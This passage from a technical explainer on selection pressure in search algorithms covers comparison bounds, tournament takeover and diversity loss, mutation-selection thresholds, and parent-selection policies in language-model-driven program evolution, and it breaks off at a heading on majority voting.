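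On the sphere function, large pools are much less useful. Comparing two candidates shows which is nearer the optimum, and therefore which side of the flat boundary halfway between them the optimum is on. A pool of n candidates has fewer than n² such boundaries, and Teytaud and Fournier use this to show that at most n^(2d) rankings are possible in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, a full ranking of 1,000 candidates therefore gives at most 199 bits, although 1,000 items can be ordered in enough ways to give about 8,500 bits. The speed-up is again logarithmic once the pool is large. Teytaud and Fournier suggest that a number of processors proportional to the number of dimensions may be a reasonable choice, since their algorithm with 2d candidates per round already halves the range in every dimension. In 2008 they didn't know whether an algorithm could do as well with a pool of about that size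 if it learned only which candidates survived.

An algorithm that uses the score values can avoid the bound. If it knows that the score is exactly the distance to the optimum, it can work out the optimum's position in d dimensions from d + 1 evaluations, or 11 in ten dimensions, much as a satellite receiver finds its position from its distances to several satellites. This doesn't contradict the entropy theorem, because an exact distance can take infinitely many values.

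The bound applies again when scores are coarse. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys a version of the argument in which each evaluation returns one of k possible scores and so gives at most log₂ k bits. A grader who gives whole marks from 1 to 10 provides at most about 3.3 bits per candidate. At that rate, the ten-dimensional problem takes at least 30 evaluations, one more than the minimum for a search that ranks everything. Doerr adds that the true number is often higher because the scores are rarely equally likely. For example, a candidate much better than the current best is usually unlikely.

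Using more information doesn't guarantee a better search. Li and Tan point out that someone could easily design an algorithm that uses as much information as CMA-ES and doesn't work. Performance also depends on whether the algorithm uses the information in a way that suits the problem.

### Prior knowledge

The figure of 99 comparisons applies when the optimum could be anywhere. In practice, people often know a lot about where to look, which can greatly reduce the number.

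With a small change, the proof shows that if an algorithm's best guess before any comparisons has probability q of being right, its chance of success after m comparisons is at most 2^m times q. If q is one in a thousand, nine comparisons might be enough to succeed half the time. A language model that has learned from many similar programs could supply such a first guess, and the search would then need far fewer comparisons than a random sampler.

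Doerr gives an extreme case in which a shortlist of L solutions is certain to contain an optimum. Testing the entries in random order then finds an optimum after at most (L + 1)/2 evaluations on average. With 99 entries, that is at most 50 evaluations, however many solutions exist outside the shortlist. If the shortlist contains no optimum, testing its entries will never find one.

The target may also be easier than the optimum. Suppose any solution in the best 1% will do, and that before the search every solution has a 1% chance of being in that group. By the same argument, the minimum number of comparisons needed to succeed half the time falls to six. The figure of 99 is therefore not a forecast of how long a search will take when a good solution is enough.

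The bound can also be far too low. In a problem called Needle, every solution except one has the same score. Comparing the others doesn't help locate the right one, so the search has to try solutions until it finds it. With a million solutions, this takes about 500,000 evaluations on average, while the entropy bound is about 20.

A problem that needs few evaluations can still be hard to compute. Doerr discusses the search for a network's largest clique, which is the largest group whose members are all directly linked. In a network of 100 people, an algorithm can check all 4,950 pairs with one query each, work out the largest clique from the results, and submit it as the 4,951st query. Working out the answer could take an impractically long time, because no one knows a fast method for large networks, but the query count doesn't include that work.

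### Robustness

Many algorithms use only comparisons between scores, even though the score values contain more information. Gelly, Ruette and Teytaud (2007) argue in *Comparison-Based Algorithms are Robust and Randomized Algorithms are Anytime* that ignoring the values makes a search robust to changes in the scale of the score.

Early genetic algorithms often chose parents with probability proportional to their scores. If two candidates score 1 and 2, this method chooses the better one two-thirds of the time. Adding 100 to both scores reduces that to 50.2%, although the candidates haven't changed. A tournament isn't affected, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

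Rescaling the score can make methods that use slopes perform much worse. Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the score to choose its next step, works very well when the score is the squared distance to the optimum but doesn't converge when the score is the square root of the distance. Both scores put all candidates in the same order, so a search that only compares candidates behaves identically on both.

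Gelly and colleagues prove a worst-case result for any set of score functions that includes every order-preserving distortion of each of its members. If a deterministic algorithm is guaranteed to get within some distance of the optimum on every function in the set after a given number of evaluations, then some algorithm that only compares scores has the same guarantee.

The proof converts the first algorithm into the second. Each time the second algorithm evaluates a candidate, it replaces the real score with an invented one that preserves the order of all the candidates so far, then passes the invented score to the first algorithm. Some distortion of the real function would have produced exactly these invented scores, and the first algorithm's guarantee covers that distortion. So the first algorithm must still succeed, even though the only information it has received about the real scores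 is their order.

They also tested how much such distortions matter in practice by giving five algorithms 256 evaluations each on several standard functions. One of the five, LBFGSB, estimates slopes from differences in score, while the others only compare scores. On an easy ten-dimensional function with a minimum of −450, LBFGSB reached the minimum. After the researchers distorted the scores, it averaged about 43,700, worse than the 14,900 from random search. Pattern search reached −449 with or without the distortion.

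This test was harsh because the researchers built the distortion during each run, using the construction from their proof. Most real scores aren't that adversarial. Without the distortion, LBFGSB had the best results on four of the seven functions in ten dimensions. In 50 dimensions, pattern search beat it on six of the seven, even with undistorted scores. Estimating the slope once in 50 dimensions takes 51 evaluations, so a limit of 256 evaluations allows only about five estimates.

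The argument for using only comparisons is strongest when nobody knows what the differences between scores mean. If a grader gives three answers 6, 7 and 9, the gap between 7 and 9 may not mean twice as much improvement as the gap between 6 and 7. An engineer who measures fuel consumption in litres has much less reason to keep only the order of the measurements.

Gelly and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only distortions that preserve the order of the candidates, so it does not apply when a grader ranks a wrong answer above a correct one.

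## How small tournaments add up over generations

A tournament uses only the order of the scores, so we can work out how it changes a population without knowing what the scores mean. One small tournament changes the population little, but an evolutionary algorithm holds tournaments in every generation, and their effects multiply.

### The compounding rule

Let F(x) be the share of a population that scores x or lower. If a tournament draws k candidates with replacement, its winner scores x or lower with probability F(x)^k, by the same argument as for best-of-n. If copies of the winners fill the next generation and nothing else changes, the distribution of scores in a very large population becomes F^k. Each later generation raises the distribution to the power k again, so after t generations it is F^(k^t).

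Running t generations of tournaments of size k has the same effect as choosing once among k^t candidates from the first generation. With k = 4, five generations are equivalent to one choice among 1,024 candidates, so they can make an outcome at most 1,024 times as likely as it was without selection.

The KL divergence grows faster than the number of rounds because later rounds favour the same candidates as earlier ones. With no ties in the first generation, one round at k = 4 gives 0.64 nats and five rounds give 5.93.

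This table shows how much of the population consists of copies of the original top 1%.

| Generations | Equivalent pool, k = 2 | Share from top 1% | Equivalent pool, k = 4 | Share from top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0% | 4 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.7% | 64 | 47% |
| 5 | 32 | 28% | 1,024 | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 128 | 72% | 16,384 | over 99.9% |

Goldberg and Deb derived the rule and compared it with a simulation of three-way tournaments in a population of 256. The two agreed well.

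In a population of 100, five rounds of selection with tournaments of four (k = 4) are equivalent to picking the best of 1,024 draws from the same 100 candidates. Most of those draws are repeats, so selection alone can't produce anything better than the best of the 100. When mutation supplies new candidates, how much the gains compound depends on how much of a parent's quality its children inherit. If every child were a new random candidate, each generation would start again from the generator's distribution.

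### How fast the best candidate takes over

Suppose one candidate in a population of N has the highest score. The share of the population below it starts at 1 − 1/N, and after t generations it is (1 − 1/N)^(k^t). Goldberg and Deb treat the takeover as complete when all but one of the members are copies of the best, which means that this share has fallen to 1/N. For a large population, k^t must then be about N ln N. Taking logarithms gives the takeover time:

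t ≈ (ln N + ln ln N)/ln k.

For N = 1,000, the numerator is 6.91 + 1.93 = 8.84. Dividing by ln 2 gives 12.8 generations, and dividing by ln 7 gives 4.5.

| Population size | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.7 | 11.9 | 8.4 |

A large population does little to slow takeover. Increasing the population from a thousand members to a million less than doubles the takeover time. Increasing the tournament size k also has diminishing returns, since halving the takeover time requires squaring k.

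Unreliable comparisons slow the spread of the best candidate. If the better of two candidates wins with probability p, a rare best candidate leaves about 2p copies instead of two. With p = 0.75 and a population of 1,000, iterating Goldberg and Deb's equation gives a takeover time of about 27 generations, roughly twice the time with perfect comparisons. Goldberg and Deb also found that two-way tournaments have the same expected effect as linear ranking, which sorts the population and assigns copies in numbers that decrease linearly from best to worst.

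A short takeover time doesn't mean the search finds the best solution quickly. Goldberg and Deb warn that real genetic algorithms also have to assemble good solutions from parts, often with noisy information about which parts are good. They suggest using takeover time as a rough guide to how long an algorithm can run before mutation becomes its main way of exploring.

The pressure can also change during a run while k stays the same. Xie and Zhang note that after a few generations, many candidates have equal or nearly equal scores. If 30% of the population shares the top score, a four-way tournament picks one of them 76% of the time. They argue that such groups can dominate the population too early, and that setting the tournament size isn't always enough to control the pressure. In *Parameter Control Methods for Selection Operators in Genetic Algorithms*, Vajda, Eiben and Hordijk compared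 ways of varying the pressure during a run on three groups of test functions. They concluded that performance often improves when the pressure varies.

### Candidates lost by chance

The compounding rule describes what happens on average in a large population. In a finite population, some candidates disappear without losing to anyone.

Filling a generation of N members takes N tournaments of size k, or kN random draws. A given member is never drawn with probability (1 − 1/N)^(kN), or about e^−k. At k = 2, about 13.5% of the population never enters a tournament. This falls to 5.0% at k = 3 and about 0.1% at k = 7.

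The best candidate runs the same risk unless the algorithm protects it through elitism. Even if it survives the first generation, it may have only one or two copies, which chance can remove in the next. In a large population, the number of copies it leaves follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the tournament size, k. The probability that all its copies eventually disappear is the smallest solution of q = e^(−k(1−q)), which is about 20% at k = 2, 6% at k = 3 and 2% at k = 4. A single best candidate therefore takes over in about four out of five runs with two-way tournaments.

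Entering a tournament doesn't guarantee survival either. In 1995, Tobias Blickle and Lothar Thiele proposed measuring the loss of diversity, which is the proportion of a population that leaves no copies in the selection phase. They estimated it for tournaments as

k^(−1/(k−1)) − k^(−k/(k−1)),

which is 25% at k = 2. Motoki, in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, showed that this is too low. The correct figure for a large population is 43.2%.

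The difference arises because Blickle and Thiele's method compares the average distribution of scores before and after selection, as if each member left exactly its expected number of copies, when the actual number is random. In a two-way tournament, a member whose score is higher than a share u of the population leaves 2u copies on average. If every member left exactly that many, those in the lower half would each lose 1 − 2u copies, which adds up to 25% of the population. When the number is random, a member leaves no copies with probability e^(−2u), so even members in the upper half often leave none. Averaged over the whole population, this probability is (1 − e^−2)/2, or 43.2%.

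| Tournament size | Never enters a tournament | Leaves no copies | Blickle and Thiele's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 43.2% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 50.4% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 56.1% | 47.2% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 73.3% | 69.7% |

At k = 2, almost a third of the members that leave no copies never entered a tournament. At k = 7, nearly all of them entered at least one and lost. A larger tournament leaves fewer members unsampled but loses more of the population overall. Truncation also loses members by chance. If the algorithm draws parents at random from the top half, Motoki's formula gives a loss of 56.8% of the population, made up of the 50% that the rule excludes and 6.8% that are eligible but never drawn.

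Chance removes candidates even without selection. At k = 1, a tournament is a random draw, and 36.8% of a large population leaves no copies. Biologists call such random changes genetic drift. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies drift in tournaments and other selection schemes.

Drift matters most when all candidates have the same score. Tournaments of any size then pick winners at random, and the whole population eventually descends from one member. By a standard result in population genetics, this takes about 2N generations on average for a population of size N, or 2,000 generations for a population of 1,000. When scores differ, a takeover can remove the same variety in about 13 generations. All the winner's traits spread, whether or not they contributed to its score.

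### The minimum pressure a search needs

So far the children have been exact copies of their parents. Mutation changes most of them, and if selection is too weak, mutation can destroy good solutions faster than tournaments can copy them.

Suppose each candidate is a string of L bits, and mutation flips each bit with probability c/L, so that c bits flip on average. A child is then identical to its parent with probability (1 − c/L)^L, or about e^−c. If there are N tournaments of size k per generation in a population of N, each member enters any given tournament with probability at most k/N. On average, it therefore becomes a parent at most k times and leaves at most about k·e^−c unchanged copies.

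If the tournament size k is below e^c, the best candidate leaves less than one unchanged copy on average. At the common setting c = 1, the threshold is about 2.72, so the best candidate averages 0.74 unchanged copies in two-way tournaments and 1.10 in three-way tournaments. Falling below the threshold may not matter early in a search, when mutation often finds improvements. But near the optimum almost every bit is already correct, so most mutations make the candidate worse.

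*On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2010) describes how progress stops once mutation removes high-scoring members of the population as fast as selection adds them. The problem it studies scores a string by the number of correct bits at its start. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) derives the mutation probability at which the best class dies out in a model with two-way tournaments.

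Per Kristian Lehre proved in 2010 that too little selection leads to exponential running times for a wide range of algorithms. Doerr (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift*, gave a simpler proof with explicit numbers. For strings of bits, his result requires the following:

- Every member of the first generation is a uniformly random string.
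- Every later generation consists entirely of mutated children, each with one parent. There is no elitism.
- Mutation flips each bit independently with the same probability p, which is at most one half.
- Until the search reaches its target, no member becomes a parent more than α times per generation on average, where α is at least 1 and ln α is at most p(L − 1).

Let γ = 1 − (ln α)/(pL), and let b be about L/(4/γ² − 1). Apart from factors that grow only as a power of L, the expected number of evaluations needed to find a particular string is at least (2/γ)^b. If γ stays above some fixed positive number as the strings get longer, b grows in proportion to L and the running time is exponential. For tournaments, α = k and pL = c, so γ = 1 − (ln k)/c, which is positive exactly when k < e^c.

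At c = 1 and k = 2, γ is 0.31 and b is about 2.4% of L. For 1,000-bit strings, b is about 24 wrong bits, and getting much closer to the optimum than that takes exponential time.

In Doerr's example with 500-bit strings and c = 1, the algorithm keeps the best half of each generation's children as parents, so each parent has two children on average (α = 2). It needs more than 13 million evaluations on average to find the optimum, whatever the population size, even if the score just counts correct bits. The same bound applies to two-way tournaments, which also have α = 2. Repeating the calculation for 1,000 bits gives a bound of about 1.7 × 10^16 evaluations.

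The proof gives each member a weight that depends on its distance from the optimum. In the 500-bit example, a perfect string has a weight of 1, and each wrong bit divides the weight by about 6.7. Close to the optimum, a child has on average at most 49.5% of its parent's weight, and two children together have at most 99%, so the total weight of these members shrinks from one generation to the next. Members further away add only a tiny amount. Unless the population is enormous, the expected total therefore stays far below 1, and a perfect string is very unlikely to appear in any given generation.

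The required tournament size rises quickly with the mutation rate. At c = 0.5 the threshold is 1.65, so two-way tournaments are above it, but c = 2 requires tournaments of at least eight, and c = 3 at least 21. Doerr also considers a mutation operator that picks its rate at random and occasionally makes very large changes. For long strings, this operator's threshold is about 6.1.

Older algorithms that choose parents in proportion to their scores have a similar problem. When the score counts correct bits, the population's average stays at about half the maximum or higher, so even a nearly perfect member becomes a parent only about twice per generation. Doerr proves that for long strings, such an algorithm almost certainly needs exponential time to get 97.1% of the bits right, regardless of population size.

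### What happens above the threshold

Passing the threshold makes success on simple functions possible but not certain. Doerr sketches an argument that, for the algorithm that keeps the best of each generation's children, growth in the number of top-level candidates is enough for a polynomial running time if the score counts correct bits and the population is large enough. Three-way tournaments at c = 1 produce the same kind of growth, because each of the best candidates leaves an average of 1.10 unchanged copies while such candidates are rare.

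The best candidates persist only by a narrow margin, though. As they become more common, they increasingly meet each other in tournaments, and their growth slows. If they make up a share x of a large population, unchanged copies of them make up (1 − (1 − x)^k)/e of the next generation. Their share levels off where this equals x, at about 10% for k = 3, 25% for k = 4 and 35% for k = 7. In a population of 20, 10% is only two candidates, and chance could easily remove both.

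*The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA* (2019) examines the effect of population size near the threshold. The (μ,λ) EA creates λ children per generation and keeps the best μ as parents. If λ is at least e times μ, and μ is somewhat larger than L^(2/3), the search takes on the order of L log L generations. This holds even when the number of top candidates fluctuates at random with almost no tendency to grow, because in a large population the group lasts long enough for some of its descendants to reach a higher level and establish themselves there. In smaller populations, the group tends to die out first, and the search can take a very long time.

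### When low-ranked parents work better

The threshold doesn't apply if the algorithm always keeps its best candidates. Steady-state algorithms do this by creating one child at a time and removing the worst member of the enlarged population. The best candidate then stays in the population even if it never becomes a parent.

Removing the worst member creates a lot of pressure by itself. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, an early steady-state program, over the time it takes to create N children, where N is the population size. They calculated that even if the program chose parents at random, the number of copies of a rare best candidate would grow by a factor of e in that time, compared with 2 for one generation of two-way tournaments. In a population of 1,000, takeover would take about 6.9 such periods, compared with 12.8 generations of two-way tournaments.

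Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* that this is often too much pressure, and that such algorithms should favour low-ranked parents. Their main test function, TwoMax, has two opposite optima, a string of all ones and a string of all zeros. A candidate's score is how far its number of ones is from L/2. The aim is to find both optima, because in a real problem either could be the better one.

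Choosing parents at random provably almost always fails on long strings. Even if the population is as large as any fixed power of L, finding the second optimum still takes exponential time. The problem begins early because one member of the random first generation usually has a clear lead over all the others, and its descendants fill the population before the rest can catch up. Earlier work had assumed that this takeover happened only when the search had almost reached both optima.

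Suppose each string has 10,000 bits and every surviving member has at least 5,150 ones. A child with more zeros than ones can match their scores only if it has at most 4,850 ones, so one round of mutation would have to remove at least 300 ones. With an average of one flip per child, this will practically never happen.

Always choosing the worst member as the parent solves the problem. The algorithm then picks both the parent and the member it removes from the lowest-scoring candidates, breaking ties at random. Each side is equally likely to gain a member from the other, so the difference in their sizes follows a fair random walk. With μ members, the walk typically takes about μ² changes to eliminate one side. If the algorithm flips exactly one bit per child, each change raises a member's score by one, so every member reaches an optimum after at most about μL changes. If μ is sufficiently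 larger than L, the search therefore almost always finds both optima before either side dies out.

This strategy can keep choosing the same parent and make no progress if the worst member is at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Corus and colleagues therefore recommend inverse tournaments, which draw a few members at random and choose the least fit as the parent.

They tested this on 200-bit strings, with 1,000 runs per setting. Inverse tournaments of three generally found both optima of TwoMax about as often as always choosing the worst member, or more often. Ordinary tournaments did worse than random parent selection. On a version of TwoMax with one side cut short, always choosing the worst member succeeded in at most about half the runs, even with large populations, while inverse tournaments did better. Large inverse tournaments wasted time on members stuck at the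 end of the shorter side, so the researchers recommend keeping the tournaments small.

TwoMax alone isn't a strong argument for inverse tournaments. Corus and colleagues acknowledge that a simple hill climber, which keeps one candidate and accepts only changes that don't lower its score, also finds both optima if it restarts several times. They therefore studied a many-branched function on which restarts fail, and proved that inverse tournaments efficiently find all of its many optima, including whichever one scores highest.

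Favouring low-ranked parents found better solutions more often than random parent selection on two standard hard problems. The first, MaxSat, is to find the assignment of true and false values that satisfies as many logical conditions as possible. The second, the multidimensional knapsack problem, is to choose the most valuable set of items within several resource limits. On MaxSat, however, independent runs of algorithms that keep only one candidate beat all the population methods.

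## Parent selection in evolutionary search with language models

The evolutionary algorithms in the previous section mutate a candidate by flipping bits at random. Newer systems use a language model as the mutation operator. The model rewrites an existing program, and the new version can become a parent.

Google DeepMind presented one such system, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of it. ShinkaEvolve, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer samples. ThetaEvolve also updates the language model's weights during the search.

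### One cycle of the search

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that existing systems share. The search chooses a parent from a database of scored programs, has a language model rewrite it, runs the new program to score it, and adds the result to the database. Sometimes the model receives two or more parents and combines their ideas.

A common test is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each candidate is a program that computes an arrangement. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports a sum of 2.63598 within 150 program evaluations, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's result.

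ShinkaEvolve keeps a limited archive, which held 40 programs in this experiment, and a finite selection rule picks the parent. The rule they used, weighted sampling, multiplies two factors. The first depends on the program's score F:

s = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(F − m)))

Here m is the median score and λ sets the selection pressure. The second factor is 1/(1 + c), where c is the number of children the program already has. For circle packing, λ was 10. If the median score is 2.50, the best is 2.63, and neither program has children, a program at the median has a weight of 0.50 and the best has 0.79. Once the best program has one child, its weight falls to 0.39, and the program at the median becomes the more likely parent.

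ShinkaEvolve also offers a power-law rule, which weights the program ranked r by r^(−α). This table compares the chance that different rules choose the top program out of 40.

| Rule | Chance of choosing the top program |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.5% |
| Tournament, k = 3 | 7.3% |
| Weighted sampling, equal numbers of children | at most 9.5% |
| Tournament, k = 7 | 16% |
| Power law, α = 1 | 23% |
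| Power law, α = 2 | 62% |
| Hill climbing (always the best) | 100% |

The limit on weighted sampling arises because s never exceeds 1 and is 0.5 or more for at least half of the programs.

Many of these systems also divide the population into islands, which evolve separately. ShinkaEvolve picks an island at random and then a parent from it. With two islands, each produces about half the children, even if every program on one of them scores badly. The best program therefore can't take over the whole population unless it migrates, and ShinkaEvolve doesn't migrate an island's best program. Its circle-packing run used two islands with no migration.

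The table understates the total pressure because the prompt includes programs besides the parent as inspiration. For circle packing, it included two top-scoring programs and four from the archive. The best programs can therefore influence a child without being its parent.

### Weighted sampling and hill climbing

Lange and colleagues compared weighted sampling with simpler strategies on circle packing, including hill climbing and best-of-n. Best-of-n always starts from the initial program and gives the model no feedback. It selects only once, so with 150 samples it can make any program at most 150 times as likely as it would be in a single sample, while the other strategies can build on earlier improvements.

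Lange and colleagues report that weighted sampling did best. Hill climbing improved quickly at first and then stalled, while "random search" did worst. They don't define random search separately, so it may mean choosing parents at random or be another name for the best-of-n baseline. If it was best-of-n, its poor performance shows the value of building on earlier programs, not of choosing parents by score.

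The discussion also gives no final scores or number of runs per strategy. It presents the result as holding for all tasks, but the accompanying chart covers only circle packing. That problem may now be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (Yoo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested four search systems on it with Claude Sonnet 5, and the best run of each reached a score of 2.636.

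### Four policies in OpenEvolve

The same paper, from October 2026, compares four parent-selection policies in OpenEvolve. The searches evolved prompts for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

The first policy always chooses the best program. The second is OpenEvolve's default, which sorts programs into a grid by features such as complexity and keeps the best in each cell. A new program therefore only has to outscore the one in its own cell to be kept. The third chooses among programs that have the top score on at least one question, favouring those that have the top score on many.

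The fourth policy lists the program that solves the most questions, then the one that solves the most of the remaining questions, and so on. It then chooses a parent from this list, with each program's probability proportional to the square of the number of questions it added. If three programs add 60, 20 and 10 questions, their probabilities are 88%, 10% and 2%.

| Policy | HotpotQA test score | IFBench test score |
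|---|---|---|
| Always the best program | 64.0% | 65.9% |
| Grid (default) | 66.7% | 69.5% |
| Top on at least one question | 64.3% | 69.2% |
| Roster | 69.3% | 70.0% |

Each setting had only one run of 100 rounds, and the researchers evaluated each result once. The roster came first on both tasks, and always choosing the best program came last on both. If all four policies were equally good, each would still have a one-in-16 chance of coming last on both tasks.

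Another experiment in the paper suggests that luck played a large part. Yoo and colleagues varied the exponent in the roster policy on HotpotQA, again with one run each. An exponent of 2 squares the numbers, as above, and higher exponents favour the top program more. Exponents of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 scored 58.7%, 66.0%, 57.0% and 69.3%. Always choosing the top program, the limit as the exponent grows, scored 64.0%. The scores show no trend as pressure increases. Yoo and colleagues suggest that each exponent directs repeated edits to different programs and so leads the search down a different path, but two runs with the same exponent could also take different paths.

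The winning policy was close to greedy. By the end of its HotpotQA run, its best program solved 219 of the 300 validation questions (73%), so all the other programs together could solve at most 81 that it missed. If the policy built its roster from these questions, the top program had at least an 88% chance of being the next parent. The result is therefore poor evidence for spreading effort across many parents.

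Yoo and colleagues repeated one full search on DABStep, a set of questions about payments data. The two runs used the same settings but scored 137 and 114 out of 150 on held-out questions.

If the spread among the four exponents, a standard deviation of about six points, is entirely due to chance, then detecting the five-point gap between first and last place on HotpotQA would take about 20 runs per policy by the usual statistical standards. Detecting the gap between the roster and the default would take nearly 80.

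### Tournament sizes in practice

Genetic programming, an older method, makes random changes to small programs, and researchers can run it many more times. They often test it on symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a dataset.

In *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI*, Hernandez, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four OpenAI models, none of them current, to write the parent-selection code for such a system. In some attempts, the models had access to research papers on selection. Of the 833 tournament rules they wrote, 97% used a tournament size of 3 or 7, and the size depended largely on the model. GPT-4o chose 3 in 251 of 252 cases, and GPT-4.1 mini chose 7 in 250 of 252.

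A larger k increases selection pressure. In the study's population of 500, the best candidate would take over in about seven generations with k = 3 and about four with k = 7 if selection acted alone.

The study also provides an accidental comparison of the two tournament sizes. When the models worked from a single prompt without access to papers, GPT-4o always used tournaments of size 3 and GPT-4.1 mini always used size 7. The larger tournaments had the lower median error on all six test problems. On the Airfoil problem, the median squared error was 79 with size 7 and 218 with size 3. Each median comes from 21 runs. Other differences in the code could have contributed to these gaps.

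Much larger tournaments sometimes work better still. In *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2023) evolved programs to pass sets of input-output tests, and 30 was the best of the tournament sizes they tried.

### Lexicase selection

A tournament reduces all of a program's test results to one score. Lexicase selection considers the tests one at a time. It puts them in random order and keeps only the programs with the best result on the first test. It then filters the survivors by the second test, and continues until one program remains or the tests run out. If several programs remain after the last test, it picks one at random. It reshuffles the tests for each parent it selects.

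This invented example has three programs and four tests. The tournament draws three times with replacement and compares the number of tests passed.

| Program | Tests passed | Chance under lexicase | Chance in a three-way tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2 and 3 | 75% | 70% |
| Q | 1 and 2 | 0% | 26% |
| R | 4 | 25% | 4% |

R has the lowest total, but it is the only program that passes test 4, so it wins whenever that test comes first. Q never wins, because P passes every test that Q passes and one more. Lexicase selection preserves specialists, but it never chooses a program that does fairly well on every test without being the best on any of them.

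In regression, two programs rarely have exactly the same error, so the first test would usually decide the winner. Epsilon-lexicase avoids this by keeping every program within some margin of the best. A common margin is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far the population's errors typically lie from their median.

Hernandez and colleagues compared epsilon-lexicase with three-way tournaments on the six regression problems, running each method 21 times per problem. Epsilon-lexicase had significantly lower error on five problems and did not differ significantly on the sixth. A larger tournament might have narrowed the gap. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4.1 mini's seven-way tournaments had lower median errors on two problems than the epsilon-lexicase rules that GPT-5 mini wrote with access to papers.

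The margin used in epsilon-lexicase selection matters too. With access to papers, GPT-4o usually wrote epsilon-lexicase rules instead of tournaments, but most of these rules had a fixed margin of 0.1 or less. Earlier researchers had found that margins of 1 or 5 worked best on these problems. On Airfoil, the median error rose from 218 to 1,085.

### Selection rules written by language models

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested on a larger scale whether language models could invent better rules. Eight models wrote ten rules each, and every rule ran on 12 datasets with five random seeds, using a population of 200 for 100 generations.

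The table gives R², the share of the variation in the data that the best formula explains. The figures for the two standard rules are medians over 60 runs. Each model's figure is the median of its ten rules' medians.

| Selection rule | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic epsilon-lexicase | 0.864 | 0.643 |
| Five-way tournament | 0.817 | 0.597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's rules | 0.797 | 0.592 |
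| Claude Sonnet 4.6's rules | 0.794 | 0.589 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2's rules | 0.595 | 0.534 |

By average instead of median, lexicase barely beat the tournament, at 0.730 against 0.728 on training data and 0.572 against 0.565 on new data.

One rule from Kimi K2.5 scored 0.880 on training data, higher than lexicase. But on new data, the best of all 80 generated rules scored 0.637, slightly below lexicase, even though it had the advantage of being picked using those same scores.

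Kimi's rule gradually raises the tournament size from two to eight. It mostly favours programs with unusual errors early in the run and programs with low error later. The best training rule from each of the eight models changed its behaviour in some way during the run. However, the prompt mentioned that the rule could use the current stage of the search, so this similarity isn't independent evidence for increasing the pressure. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Kimi's rule with a fixed tournament size.

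### Down-sampling the tests

Running the tests often takes much more compute than choosing the parents. Down-sampling saves compute by using only some of the tests in each generation. If a problem has 200 tests and each generation uses 20, the same number of test runs is enough for ten times as many generations.

A random subset can miss an important test. Informed down-sampling reduces this risk by running a small part of the population on every test, then choosing tests that different groups of programs solve, since a second test solved by the same programs adds little information.

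Boldi and colleagues tested random and informed down-sampling on six programming problems. Earlier studies had shown that down-sampling helps lexicase selection, and in these tests it also significantly improved success rates with tournaments and two other selection schemes. The strength of selection didn't affect the benefit. Informed down-sampling beat random down-sampling when the selection scheme helped preserve variety, as lexicase does.

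Tests can take even longer when the candidates are themselves AI systems. On DABStep, each question takes 3 to 10 minutes, so scoring one candidate on all 300 training questions one at a time would take 15 to 50 hours. Yoo and colleagues tested candidates on some questions and estimated their results on similar ones. They used these estimates to choose which failures the next rewrite should address. The resulting program solved 286 training questions, compared with 95 when the search chose questions at random. This comparison used one run per method, but the gap is much larger than the difference between the two runs with identical settings, which solved 286 and 248.

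### Weak, moderate and greedy selection

The experiments give some reason not to always choose the best program as the parent. Hill climbing stalled in ShinkaEvolve, and the greedy policy came last on both tasks in OpenEvolve. But no scores were reported for the ShinkaEvolve result, and the OpenEvolve result comes from one run per task, with a nearly greedy policy coming first. The evidence against choosing parents at random is even weaker, because ShinkaEvolve's comparison is the only one that may have tested random selection.

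The evidence doesn't show which level of pressure between these extremes is best. Seven-way tournaments did better than three-way ones in regression, and 30-way tournaments did best in program synthesis. These sizes don't transfer directly to a small archive, because a 30-way tournament chooses the top program about 6% of the time in a population of 500 but 53% of the time in an archive of 40.

The right pressure probably also depends on the budget. Hill climbing's early lead could make it a sensible choice for a short search. In one of ShinkaEvolve's other tasks, scoring each candidate required training a small language model, so Lange and colleagues ran only 30 rounds. With so few rounds, a search might end before hill climbing stalls.

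Improving the generator may help more than adjusting the selection rule. In another DABStep experiment, Yoo and colleagues kept the selection policy fixed and changed what the model could do when rewriting a program. When the model had to rewrite the program in one step, the search never improved on the initial program, which solved 101 of the 300 training questions. Letting the model query the database and edit the program step by step raised the number solved to 202, and also letting it test its changes before submitting them raised the number to 286.

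## Majority votes over a fixed pool of answers

The searches in the previous section choose parents by score, while a plurality vote only counts matching answers. As the pool grows, best-of-n can select ever rarer outcomes, but a vote moves towards the generator's most frequent (modal) answer, and adding votes has no further effect once that answer wins every time.

### The modal-answer limit

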